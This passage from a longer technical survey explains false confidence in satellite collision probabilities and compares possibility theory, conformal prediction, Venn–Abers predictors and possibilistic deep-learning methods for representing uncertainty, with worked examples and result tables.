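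Step 4 depends on additivity, the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its denial must sum to 1. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) explains the effect by dividing a false claim into many small false claims, none of which the data completely refute. Each keeps a little probability, and the total can be large. A possibility measure avoids this because it takes the maximum of the small claims' values instead of their sum.

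### The possibility of a collision

To apply possibility theory to the satellites, give each point in the plane a possibility equal to the chance of a tracking error at least as large as its distance from the estimate. For a point at distance r from the estimate, this is exp(−r²/2S²). The possibility of a collision is the highest value anywhere in the collision circle. If D is greater than R, the nearest point of the circle is D − R away from the estimate, and the possibility is

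exp(−(D − R)²/2S²).

If D is R or less, the estimate itself is a collision and the possibility is 1.

At D/R = 5 and S/R = 10, the formula gives a collision a possibility of exp(−0.08), or about 0.92. The necessity of a collision is 0, because the estimated point is a miss and has possibility 1. The range is therefore 0 to 0.92 for a collision and 0.08 to 1 for a miss, so the data provide very little support for safety. The standard calculation gives single probabilities of 0.4 percent for a collision and 99.6 percent for a miss. Across the five ratios in the table, the possibility of a collision rises as the data get worse, from 0.0003 to 0.14, 0.52, 0.92 and 0.999.

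These numbers also satisfy a criterion that Balch and colleagues adopt from the statisticians Ryan Martin and Chuanhai Liu. Whatever the true value is, a false claim has at most an α chance of receiving a necessity of 1 − α or more. This guarantee is the validity condition from earlier, stated for false claims instead of true ones. It applies to a fixed unknown quantity, while conformal prediction provides a related guarantee for outcomes that have not happened yet.

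The satellite formula meets the criterion. The true crossing point gets a possibility of 0.05 or less only when the tracking error is among the largest 5 percent, and any true claim is at least as possible as the true point. An operator who acts whenever the possibility of a collision is above 0.05 will therefore catch at least 95 percent of real collisions, whatever the ratio of S to R. This guarantee, like the standard calculation, depends on the assumed error distribution being right. Giving up additivity is not enough by itself, since a method could depart from additivity only slightly and be almost as misleading as before.

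Balch and colleagues recommend a version that operators can run with existing software. Operators draw a confidence region around each satellite's predicted position and act when the two regions come within R of each other. If the regions extend four standard deviations, this method would miss at most 0.23 percent of collisions.

### Whether the false claims matter

The theorem shows only that some false claim gets too much confidence, and that claim may be one nobody would make. *No-prior Bayes reIMagined* (2025) concedes that the theorem has a trivial version. Any smooth distribution gives probability 1 to the claim that the true value differs from a given point, even when that point is the true value. According to *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens* (2023), most statisticians dismissed the theorem because they did not expect it to affect claims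 of any interest.

The claim that the satellites will miss is clearly of interest, and a later result explains why it is vulnerable to false confidence. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, considered claims that the true value lies outside a convex region, such as a circle. Suppose the true crossing point is exactly on the edge of the collision circle, and draw the tangent to the circle at that point. The calculated probability that the crossing point is on the far side of this line is above 95 percent in only 5 percent of data sets. The claim of a miss covers everything on the far side plus the parts of the near side that are outside the circle, so its probability is always higher and is above 95 percent too often.

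The excess can be large. If S equals the true distance, every possible data set gives a probability of at least exp(−1/2), or 61 percent, to the false claim that the distance is greater than it really is. Claims bounded by a straight line, such as "the second satellite will pass to the left of the first", are safe. Martin suspects that all other claims are affected to some degree but has not proved it. Anyone using the theorem to argue against a particular probability therefore has to check the shape of the claim. The claim about distance is affected because its boundary is a circle.

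### What a base rate would change

A more serious objection is that the theorem holds the true value fixed, whereas an operator faces thousands of encounters with different true values. Suppose that R is 10 metres, S is 100 metres, and the true crossing points are spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre. One encounter in 10,000 is then a real collision course, or 1,000 in 10 million. The standard calculation is calibrated except near the edge of the large circle, so about 0.4 percent of the encounters given a collision probability of 0.4 percent are collision courses. Yet the analyst is at least 99.5 percent confident of a miss in all 1,000 collision cases.

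Both statements are true. Calibration is measured over encounters given the same reported probability, and validity is measured separately over those that really are collisions. An operator who knows the base rate can reasonably use the probability to decide whether the risk of a crash justifies a manoeuvre. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) makes the general point that Bayesian probabilities are reliable over repeated use if the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing the data, matches the real frequencies. On this view, false confidence results from using the wrong prior. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, agrees that real prior information should be used where it exists, and applies the argument to cases where it does not.

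The standard satellite calculation contains a prior, not based on measurements, that treats every crossing point in an infinite plane as equally likely. Elkantassi and Davison (2021), in *Space Oddity?*, point out that any finite circle then has zero prior probability, which amounts to a prior belief that the other object will pass infinitely far away. They regard dilution as the normal behaviour of a poor estimate rather than a paradox. As the tracking error shrinks, the calculated probability moves to 1 if the satellites will collide and to 0 if they won't. Elkantassi and Davison recommend estimating the miss distance instead of the collision probability.

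Finding the real base rate is hard. Morris and colleagues tried to fit a prior to the Hubble telescope's past encounters, and the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their implementation. They also compared the sum of many calculated probabilities with a model of how much debris passes through an orbit. The two agreed for NOAA 20, but for ICESat-2 the calculated probabilities implied a much higher risk than the debris model. The base-rate objection is sound in principle, but it can't justify the present collision probability until someone has a base rate that fits.

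### The reply from confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accepted the criticism of the standard calculation but proposed a different remedy, which is to estimate the miss distance directly with a confidence distribution. A confidence distribution looks like a probability distribution, but its intervals must contain the true value at their stated rate, so a 95 percent interval must contain it 95 percent of the time. In their example, R is 2, S is 2.5 and the estimated distance is 5. The standard calculation gives a collision probability of about 5 percent, while the confidence distribution gives a collision 22 percent confidence. The 22 percent is the probability of getting an estimate of 5 or more if the true distance is exactly 2.

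They then simulated 100,000 data sets at each of several noise levels, with a true distance of 1.99, so that the satellites barely collide. As the noise increased, the standard calculation gave a higher probability of a miss. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95 percent confidence to a miss in only about 5 percent of data sets.

Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) answered in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that this works only for claims that the distance is above or below some value. If the true distance is 2, the claim that it is at most 1.5 or at least 2.5 is false, but the confidence distribution tends to give that claim a value close to 1. They admit that satellite operators have no use for this claim, but they object to calling something a distribution when it is reliable only for some kinds of claims.

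They fix this by converting the confidence distribution into a possibility distribution. Each distance gets a possibility equal to twice the confidence below it or twice the confidence above it, whichever is smaller. In the example, the possibility of a collision is then 0.44, and the earlier formula based on position gives 0.49. The increase from 0.22 to 0.44 is needed for validity across every claim about distance, and the 0.49 covers every claim about position as well. An operator who asks only about collisions can use the 0.22 without the full possibility distribution. With larger errors, the choice makes little difference. At D/R = 5 and S/R = 10, the collision-only figure is 0.88 and the position formula gives 0.92.

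The 0.22 measures how compatible the data are with a collision, so it is an upper limit of the kind that possibility theory uses. The operator shouldn't read it as a 22 percent chance of a crash. The two sides are closer on the practical question than the titles of their papers suggest.

### The cost in manoeuvres

The collision probability is still the standard measure, mostly because the alternatives require acting so often. Hejduk, Snow and Newman examined about 11,000 encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018 in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*. One day before closest approach, 33 of them exceeded the usual probability threshold. Acting whenever a 95 percent confidence ellipse touches the collision circle would have meant acting on 335. When the errors are equal in all directions, this rule is the same as acting when the possibility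 of a collision is 0.05 or more.

*Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* (Hejduk and Snow, 2024) repeated the exercise with data from 2018 to 2023 and a larger ellipse, which corresponds to a possibility of about 0.01. These are the alerts per spacecraft per year, one day ahead.

| Lowest altitude of orbit | Probability above 1 in 10,000 | Ellipse touches collision circle |
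|---|---|---|
| 600–800 km | 1.1 | 78 |
| 350–500 km | 7.8 | 247 |

A satellite that had to manoeuvre every day or two would have little time for its mission. But the ellipse rule in the table would catch about 99 percent of head-on collisions, while the probability rule often catches far fewer. Morris and colleagues estimate that a possibility-like measure with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would catch 99.99 percent of collisions but require about eight times as many manoeuvres as now. They add that the threshold could be raised to 0.1 or more and the measure would still catch the same share of collisions as the present rule. A fair comparison would count the manoeuvres each rule needs to catch the same share of collisions.

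NASA's analysts also defend on principle their practice of presuming a miss and requiring evidence before they move a satellite, because every manoeuvre uses fuel, interrupts the mission and can go wrong. Hejduk and colleagues call a low probability based on good data "safe" and a low probability based on poor data "no conclusion", but recommend no action in either case. They note that about 95 percent of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite is too small to track, so operators already accept most of the risk. That is a weak reason to ignore an object that can be tracked, and the drawbacks of manoeuvring are a stronger one. Still, "no conclusion" is a fair description of a range from 0 to 0.92, and a possibility report would show the operator that range but would not determine whether to move the satellite.

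Some operators use a compromise proposed by the engineer Salvatore Alfano. It keeps the estimated distance fixed, reduces the assumed tracking error, and reports the highest collision probability this produces. For D/R = 5, this maximum is the 1.5 percent in the first table, even if the actual S/R is 100. In Hejduk and colleagues' data, it would have flagged 75 encounters, compared with 33 and 335 for the other rules. Satcat, a software service for operators, implements this maximum and suggests requesting more tracking when the errors are large. But the maximum has no validity guarantee. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and S/R = 100, it would catch only about 17 percent of head-on collisions, although the ordinary probability would catch none.

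### When an AI risk estimate has the same problem

The satellite case depends on collisions making up a small part of the possible outcomes, so that greater uncertainty shifts probability to the safe ones. The same could happen with a self-driving car that estimates a pedestrian's position. If fog doubles the error, the calculated probability that the pedestrian is in the car's path may fall. Dilution errs on the side of caution, as an operator would want, when the desired outcome is the one that makes up a small part of the possibilities. For example, worse data would lower the calculated probability that a spacecraft will dock successfully.

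The lesson also applies only when there is no trustworthy base rate. If an assistant has answered thousands of treaty questions, its "80 percent sure" can be checked against its record, and the false confidence theorem is no reason to distrust a number that passes that check. A developer estimating the chance that a new model has a rare and dangerous flaw may have no comparable record, and the estimate then depends heavily on the prior. The theorem does not apply to a short list of candidate answers, because no region can be smaller than a single answer, but a long list can produce a similar effect. Suppose the treaty took effect in 1953 and an assistant spreads its probability evenly over 20 possible years, including 1953. It is then 95 percent confident that the treaty did not take effect that year.

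Finally, the choice between probability and possibility depends on whether the quality of the evidence varies between cases and on what the user needs to control. If S and R were the same in every encounter, the two measures would rank encounters identically, and an operator could choose a probability threshold that caught 95 percent of collisions. Because S and R vary, a single probability threshold protects some satellites much better than others. Probability is the better choice for a user who has a sound base rate and wants the best average result over many cases. A user who must limit the share of real dangers that go unnoticed needs a number whose meaning stays the same when the data get worse.

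## Conformal prediction read as a possibility distribution

The satellite guarantee depends on knowing how tracking errors are distributed, but an assistant that answers history questions has no such known distribution. Conformal prediction instead uses a record of past questions with known answers. It works with any prediction model and gives each candidate answer a number from 0 to 1 that can serve as its possibility. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered the method in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that it reverses the usual order of work, since the user fixes the confidence level first and the method then makes the answer as vague as that level requires.

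### From past questions to p-values

Suppose the assistant gives the three candidate years probabilities of 0.6 for *a*, 0.3 for *b* and 0.1 for *c*, and nobody knows whether these probabilities are reliable. Conformal prediction then has three steps.

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse an answer fits the model's prediction. A common choice is 1 minus the answer's probability, which gives the candidates scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9.
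2. Collect calibration questions, which have known answers and played no part in training, and compute the score of each correct answer. Say that nine questions give 0.42, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85.
3. For each candidate, count the calibration scores that are at least as high as its own, add 1, and divide by the number of calibration questions plus 1. The result is the candidate's p-value.

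| Candidate | Score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.4 | 9 | (9 + 1)/10 = 1 |
| *b* | 0.7 | 3 | (3 + 1)/10 = 0.4 |
| *c* | 0.9 | 0 | (0 + 1)/10 = 0.1 |

The added 1 stands for the new question. To test *b*, we suppose that *b* is right. The new question then becomes a tenth question with a known answer and a score of 0.7, so four of the ten scores are 0.7 or higher.

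The 90 percent answer set contains every candidate with a p-value above 0.1, so it is *a* and *b*. The 60 percent set is *a* alone. The 95 percent set contains all three candidates, because nine calibration questions can't produce a p-value below 0.1. Excluding any candidate at the 95 percent level takes at least 19 calibration questions, and the 99 percent level takes at least 99.

The standard conversion also turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into possibilities of 1, 0.4 and 0.1, but the two methods agree here because of the calibration scores chosen for the example. If all nine scores had been below 0.7, *b* would have received 0.1 instead of 0.4. The standard conversion assumes the assistant's probabilities are correct, while conformal prediction uses them only to measure fit and determines the possibilities from the record of past questions.

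The version described here, split conformal prediction, leaves the model fixed. Full conformal prediction retrains the model for every candidate, with the new question and that candidate added to the data. It makes better use of the data but is impractical for a large neural network.

### Strong validity

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the ten questions is equally likely. The score of the new question's right answer is then equally likely to hold any rank among the ten. Its p-value is 0.1 only if its score is the highest, which has a 1 in 10 chance, and 0.4 or less only if its score is among the four highest. Ties can only make low p-values rarer. The 90 percent set therefore misses the right answer at most 10 percent of the time, however bad the model is. A poor model leads to large sets, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024)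 notes that they can be infinite when the answer is a number.

Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, proposed treating the p-values as a possibility distribution. The upper probability of a claim is then the highest p-value among the answers it includes. They call a method strongly valid if, for every claim, every α and every exchangeable distribution, the chance that the claim is true and still gets an upper probability of α or less is at most α. This is the earlier validity condition applied to unknown outcomes. Conformal prediction meets it because a true claim includes the right answer, so its upper probability is at least the right answer's p-value. By the ranking argument, that p-value is α or less at most a fraction α of the time.

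As before, the guarantee also covers claims that a reader picks after seeing the numbers. Cella and Martin (2021), in *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems*, call this stronger property uniform validity.

The conformal guarantee is weaker than the one for satellites in one respect, because it limits how often a claim is both true and dismissed as a share of all questions. If a claim is true for only 4 percent of questions, a method could give it a possibility of 0.05 every time and still be valid. The satellite rule catches at least 95 percent of real collisions, but a conformal rule with the same threshold could dismiss every case of a rare danger. A developer can get the satellite kind of protection by calibrating on dangerous cases alone.

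Cella and Martin also argue that a single probability distribution cannot be strongly valid unless it draws on the true distribution, which nobody has. Their 2021 paper proves a version of this, related to the false confidence theorem, but the result is weaker than it seems. The proof requires only one claim to which the method never gives a probability above, say, 99 percent. Under some exchangeable distribution that claim is always true, so a true claim always gets 99 percent or less. This breaks the condition at α = 0.99, but no user would dismiss a claim because it had a probability of 99 percent.

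Their simulation of ordinary prediction intervals is better evidence of practical harm. It fitted a flexible Bayesian model to 20, 30 or 40 observations and computed a 90 percent interval for the next one. These are the shares of intervals that contained that next observation, from 5,000 data sets for each combination.

| Observations | Normal data | Cauchy data | Skew normal data |
|---|---|---|---|
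| 20 | 88.3% | 73.1% | 79.6% |
| 30 | 91.6% | 82.1% | 84.7% |
| 40 | 92.1% | 85.4% | 90.6% |

The model's prior was a standard normal distribution with the weight of one observation, but Cauchy data contain extreme values far more often than normal data. A prior with heavier tails might have done better, but the user would have had to know to choose one. The ranking argument doesn't require a prior. The next observation is equally likely to take any of the 21 ranks, so for any continuous distribution it falls between the smallest and largest of the 20 earlier ones with probability 19/21, or 90.5 percent. With Cauchy data, that interval can be very wide.

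### When no candidate reaches 1

Numerical predictions usually meet the requirement that some outcome has a possibility of 1, because the model's predicted value fits perfectly. When the outcomes come from a list of candidates, even the best candidate may fit worse than some past answers did. Cella and Martin give an example that uses the length and main food of 39 male alligators from a lake in Florida. For a 40th alligator, two metres long, the highest p-value is 0.6, for invertebrates, followed by 0.5 for fish and 0.3 for other food.

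These numbers are inconsistent as limits on probability, because "invertebrates or fish" has an upper probability of 0.6 but a lower probability of 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. One repair is to divide all the p-values by the largest, which gives 1, 0.83 and 0.5. Another is to raise only the largest to 1 and leave the others at 0.5 and 0.3. Both repairs preserve validity because neither lowers any p-value, but the second is more specific.

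Cella and Martin tested both repairs on 214 glass samples of six types, using half the samples to predict the other half. With either repair, the 95 percent answer sets contained the right type 96 percent of the time, but they averaged 3.07 types with division and 2.73 when only the top value changed. The sets from a Bayesian regression with default priors averaged 1.71 types but contained the right type only 80 percent of the time.

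Both repairs remove the original top p-value, which can be a warning. A top p-value of 0.02 would mean the best candidate fits worse than almost every past answer, perhaps because the right answer isn't on the list. Cella and Martin leave open how a possibility distribution should represent this. A developer could publish the original top p-value next to the repaired distribution.

### The credal set behind an answer set

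Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) prove in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions* that the 90 percent answer set is the smallest set to which every distribution in the credal set assigns at least 90 percent probability. In the treaty example, that set is "*a* or *b*". They acknowledge that the result follows almost directly from the membership test, but it means that anyone who runs conformal prediction already has a credal set.

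They also conclude that this credal set contains the true distribution, but that isn't guaranteed for any particular set of calibration questions. With nine calibration scores, the 90 percent prediction set contains every candidate that scores no higher than the highest one. There is a 39 percent chance (0.9⁹) that all nine scores come from the lowest 90 percent of the score distribution. If they do, the prediction set will contain the right answer for fewer than 90 percent of future questions, and the true distribution will be outside the credal set. The 90 percent guarantee is an average over calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration questions, the actual rate is usually within 2 percentage points of 90 percent.

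This averaging also helps explain how conformal prediction can learn from data even though it seems to start from complete ignorance. That puzzles Caprio and colleagues, because the set of all possible biases for the unknown coin also represents complete ignorance but does not learn. They conjecture that conformal prediction satisfies only part of the usual requirements for coherence. Its guarantee is also weaker, since its error rate holds over many data sets, while conclusions from the set of all biases must hold under every prior opinion for the data set at hand.

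An answer set also loses differences that the credal set preserves. P-values of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 give the same 90 percent set as 1, 0.2 and 0.1, although *b* is closer to being excluded in the second case. Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Epistemic Predictive Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction*, extended Caprio and colleagues' result to split conformal prediction and measured the credal set's imprecision by the widest range of probabilities it gives any event. They proved that this width equals the second-largest p-value, so it is 0.4 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

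They first presented this number as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but they call it "total conformal uncertainty" in a revised version of the paper because it also reflects randomness in the outcome. For example, a perfect model of a fair coin gives heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each. Every score is then 0.5, both p-values are 1, and the measure takes its highest value although no knowledge is missing. In *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026) look for the epistemic part in how much a model's prediction changes when it trains on each possible answer to the new question. This change shrinks as data accumulate.

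Chau and colleagues tested several such measures by rejecting the most uncertain images first and averaging the accuracy on the rest. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of images in 100 classes, the second-largest p-value scored 86.3 percent, the same as the network's second-highest probability, from which it is computed. A measure based on all the p-values scored 87.3 percent, and the entropy of the network's own probabilities did equally well. The size of the 90 percent set scored 86.1 percent. With three other nonconformity scores, 1 minus the top probability beat every credal measure in all seven comparisons. The full list of p-values is therefore worth keeping, but it may not be needed just to rank questions by difficulty.

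### What the guarantee leaves out

Exchangeability fails when the new questions differ from the calibration questions. Suppose a developer calibrates an assistant on twentieth-century treaties and users ask about medieval ones. If the right answer scores above all nine calibration scores 40 percent of the time, the 90 percent sets will contain it only 60 percent of the time, and nothing in the output will show the drop in coverage. The same problem arises when users bring only the questions they couldn't answer themselves. Caprio and colleagues explicitly rule out such changes in their theorem, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that coverage may fail when they occur.

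Even without any change, the guarantee is an average over questions. If an assistant's sets always contain the right answer for 90 well-known treaties and never for 10 obscure ones, they achieve 90 percent coverage. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a standard method calibrated jointly on questions about inventions and landmarks met its target overall but not within each category. The paper's adaptive method came close to the target in both categories. Calibrating each category separately also works, but it requires enough calibration questions in each.

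Numerical forecasts have the same weakness. If the score is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, every interval has the same width, even for a day unlike any in the training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) calls such intervals misleadingly narrow where data are sparse, and widens them by adding a measure of epistemic uncertainty to the score.

Cella and Martin doubt that any informative method can guarantee its error rate for each individual question without further assumptions. In *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty*, Javanmardi, Waegeman and colleagues (2025) derive such a guarantee, assuming that a valid credal set is already available for every question. Obtaining those sets then becomes the difficult part. The practical version of their method needs calibration data that include the true probabilities of the possible answers,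 but most data sets record only one answer per question.

### Answer sets from language models

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) applied split conformal prediction to two small, older language models, Qwen2.5-7B and the Arabic-focused Jais-adapted-7B. The models answered 2,816 multiple-choice questions in English and 4,927 in Arabic. Their own probabilities were badly overconfident. Qwen gave its answer a probability above 99 percent on 69 percent of the English questions, but only about two-thirds of those answers were right.

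The coverage of the conformal sets was nevertheless within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 combinations of model, language, target and type of probability. Mariya used 1 minus an option's probability as the score and averaged the results over 100 random divisions of the questions. The table shows the results for a target of 90 percent, after a standard correction for overconfidence. Its last column, calculated from Mariya's averages, is the coverage of the sets that excluded at least one option.

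| Model and language | Accuracy | Share of options in the average set | Sets with every option | Coverage of the other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 63% | 25% | 87% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 78% | 40% | 84% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 86% | 55% | 78% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 89% | 67% | 70% |

A set that contains every option always includes the right answer, so it raises average coverage and allows the other sets to fall below the target. For Jais in Arabic, the sets that excluded at least one option included the right answer 70 percent of the time. They contained 67 percent of the options on average, so choosing the same number of options at random would have included it 67 percent of the time. The guarantee held as stated, but it was almost worthless to a user. A more accurate model would produce smaller sets, but a user of any model still needs to know how often the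 sets that exclude something are right.

Open-ended questions are harder because they come with no list of candidate answers. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) has a language model write several clarified versions of a question and samples answers to each. The method groups answers with the same meaning and calibrates how many groups to keep. No choice of groups can include a right answer that was never sampled, so a model whose samples include the right answer for only 40 percent of questions cannot reach 90 percent coverage at any threshold.

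Azizi trained a simple classifier to predict from the question alone whether the right answer would appear among the sampled answers. Across 30 combinations of data sets and models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, coverage averaged 74 percent on the questions the classifier selected and 65 percent overall. A possibility distribution over the sampled answers would need an extra candidate, "something else". If the right answer is missing for 30 percent of questions and "something else" always gets the same possibility, that possibility must be at least 0.3 for the distribution to be valid.

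Choosing sentences from an existing text avoids this difficulty, because the text contains all the candidates. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) reports that one such method achieved coverage within 1 percentage point of the target on seven data sets.

### Yes/no questions and Venn–Abers predictors

For a yes/no question, conformal p-values always give one answer an upper probability of 1, a weakness they share with every possibility distribution. Venn–Abers predictors, which Vovk and Ivan Petej introduced in 2012, use the same kind of calibration data to produce two probabilities of "yes", both of which can be far from 0 and 1.

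In the simplest case, the assistant has given the same score to nine earlier claims, seven of which were true, and now gives it to a tenth. If we count the new claim as false, 7 of the 10 are true, and if we count it as true, 8 are, so the predictor outputs 0.7 and 0.8. When scores differ, the method merges neighbouring scores into groups until the share of true claims never falls as the score rises, once with the new claim counted as false and once with it counted as true.

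The probability computed with the actual outcome is guaranteed to be calibrated. Suppose *k* of the ten claims, including the new one, are true. That probability is then *k*/10. By exchangeability, the new claim is equally likely to be any of the ten, so its chance of being true is also *k*/10. The user doesn't know in advance which of the two probabilities is calibrated, but this matters little when they are close together. Cella and Martin mention this kind of calibration, which matches predictions to true probabilities on average, as different from their own.

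Venn–Abers predictors handle the fair coin much better than a possibility distribution does. After 9,999 tosses with 5,000 heads, they give 0.5000 and 0.5001 as the two probabilities of heads, whereas a possibility distribution that treats both sides alike is vacuous. But the gap between the two numbers reflects only the number of similar calibration examples. Suppose an assistant that knows no Swahili has guessed at 9,999 two-way vocabulary questions and got 5,000 right. Its two probabilities of being right about "kichwa" would also be 0.5000 and 0.5001, although a dictionary would settle the question.

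## Neural networks that output a possibility function

Conformal p-values and Venn–Abers predictors can't distinguish uncertainty about a coin toss from uncertainty about the word "kichwa". A neural network could if it also output how much evidence its probabilities rest on. Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, train networks to do this with a method called DAPPr (Dirichlet-approximated possibilistic posterior predictions).

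The treaty example assigned a possibility to each answer. DAPPr instead assigns possibilities to probability vectors, each of which lists a probability for every answer. For the treaty question, it might give the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) a possibility of 1 and the vector (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) a possibility of 0.4. An ordinary classifier outputs only one vector. The probabilities within a vector describe aleatoric uncertainty, and the possibilities of different vectors describe epistemic uncertainty.

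### The Dirichlet possibility function

There are infinitely many vectors, so the network can't list a possibility for each. Instead it outputs one positive number per class, α₁ to α_K, which together determine a Dirichlet possibility function. If α₀ is their sum and m_k = α_k/α₀, the possibility of a vector p is

(p₁/m₁)^α₁ × … × (p_K/m_K)^α_K.

The vector m has possibility 1. With two classes and α = (3, 1), m is (0.75, 0.25), and the even split (0.5, 0.5) has possibility (0.5/0.75)³ × (0.5/0.25) = 0.59. Multiplying both components of α by ten leaves m unchanged but raises every possibility to the tenth power.

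| α | Most possible vector | Possibility of an even split | First-class probabilities with possibility 0.1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.59 | 24% to 99% |
| (30, 10) | (0.75, 0.25) | 0.005 | 59% to 87% |

The α's act like counts of observations. After a coin lands heads three times and tails once, α = (3, 1) gives the relative likelihood of each possible bias, which is the probability of the data under that bias divided by the highest probability of the data under any bias. If every α is 0, all vectors have possibility 1 and the report is vacuous.

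Ni and colleagues reduce the function to two numbers. The aleatoric uncertainty, 1 minus the largest m_k, is 0.25 in both rows. The epistemic uncertainty, K/α₀, falls from 0.5 in the first row to 0.05 in the second.

### Updating possibilities

*Decoupling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainties with possibility theory* (Hieu, Houssineau and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory for this division. In its example, someone picks one of several unfair coins by an unknown but non-random process and tosses it. The paper assigns probabilities to the tosses but only possibilities to the identity of the coin.

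The updating rule resembles Bayes' rule: it multiplies each coin's possibility by the probability that coin gives the data, then divides by the largest product. If three coins have a 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 chance of heads and all start with possibility 1, their possibilities after one head are 0.25, 0.625 and 1. A Bayesian who started with equal probabilities would give the third coin a probability of 0.53. Adding nine more coins with a 0.2 chance of heads would lower that to 0.24, but the possibilities of the first three coins would stay the same.

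Averaging also affects ignorance differently from chance. Suppose each of 100 thermometers is either exactly right or one degree too high, and nothing favours either case. If we treat the errors as independent and the two cases as equally probable, the average error will almost certainly be near half a degree. If we instead treat both cases as fully possible, the average error could be anything from 0 to 1 degree. Hieu and colleagues prove a law of large numbers of this kind, in which every value between the most possible ones remains fully possible in the limit.

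They also prove that, as data accumulate, the influence of the starting possibilities fades and the possibility function approaches a bell shape around the best-fitting parameter. The proof requires the best-fitting parameter to approach the true one. Large neural networks don't obviously meet this condition, because many settings of their weights produce the same predictions.

### From weights to predictions

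DAPPr applies the updating rule to a network's weights. Every setting of the weights starts with possibility 1. After training, a setting's possibility is exp(−L), where L is its total loss on the training data, divided by the highest value of exp(−L) for any setting. A setting whose loss is 1 above the minimum therefore has a possibility of about 0.37. With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, this possibility is again the relative likelihood.

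To get from weights to predictions, the method gives each probability vector the highest possibility of any network that outputs it for a given image. Suppose one network with possibility 1 gives "cat" 90 percent, and three networks with possibility 0.5 each give it 60 percent. The 60 percent prediction then has a possibility of 0.5, the same as if only one of the three networks had made it. A Bayesian method would add up the networks' probabilities. If those were in the same proportions as the possibilities, the 60 percent prediction would have a probability of 0.6 and the 90 percent prediction a probability of 0.4.

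Finding this maximum over millions of weights is still impractical, so Ni and colleagues assume that a large network can change its output for one training image without affecting its fit to the others. Only that image's loss then matters. For an image labelled "cat", the target possibility of a vector is the probability that the vector gives to "cat".

To test the assumption, they forced a network to fit random labels for single images from CIFAR-100. The total loss on the other images changed by about 0.25, out of about 320. They call this change negligible, but possibilities depend on differences in loss, not the total. A difference of 0.25 multiplies a possibility by 0.78, so the approximation is reasonable but rough.

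### The training loss

The loss takes about ten lines of code and replaces cross-entropy during training. The following example applies it to an image from the first of two classes, with α = (6, 2).

1. Convert the network's raw outputs to α's. The function log(1 + eᶻ) makes each output positive, and adding 1 puts every α above 1.
2. Write the label as a vector y with a 1 for the right class, here (1, 0).
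3. Find the vector p* at which the network's possibility exceeds the target by the largest factor. The solution is (α − y)/(α₀ − 1), here (5/7, 2/7). The network gives it a possibility of 0.97 and the target gives it 0.71.
4. Holding p* fixed, take the logarithm of the network's possibility for it, here log 0.97 = −0.03.
5. Add a penalty, which is a constant λ times the sum of the squared α's of the wrong classes, here 4λ.
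6. Average the results over a batch of images and adjust the weights to reduce the average.

Lowering the possibility of p* raises the α of the right class and lowers the others. The penalty also lowers the α of the wrong classes, but it does not limit the α of the right one.

### Results on images and language models

No data set records the correct epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers usually judge a measure by how well it helps with other tasks, as the lecture slides by Chau, Hüllermeier and Sale explain. Ni and colleagues measured accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images. For detection, they accepted images in order of increasing epistemic uncertainty and averaged the percentage of accepted images that came from the familiar data set.

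The main alternative is evidential deep learning (EDL), which also outputs Dirichlet α's but uses them to define a probability distribution over vectors. The comparison included EDL and four of its variants (I-EDL, R-EDL, DAEDL and F-EDL), two prior networks (KL-PN and RKL-PN), two posterior networks (PostNet and NatPN), the set-based RS-NN, and the distance-based DUQ. It also included Monte Carlo dropout, which compares runs with random parts of the network switched off.

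| Test | DAPPr | EDL | Best other single network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 92.0 | 83.6 | 91.9 (RS-NN) | 93.8 |
| CIFAR-10, detecting house numbers | 91.7 | 79.1 | 91.2 (F-EDL) | 86.9 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 70.9 | 45.9 | 69.9 (RKL-PN) | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100, detecting house numbers | 73.3 | 56.2 | 75.4 (F-EDL) | 75.1 |
| 200 bird species, accuracy | 56.0 | 44.0 | 51.8 (R-EDL) | 52.6 |
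| 200 bird species, detecting scenery | 59.4 | 46.3 | 55.7 (R-EDL) | 47.2 |

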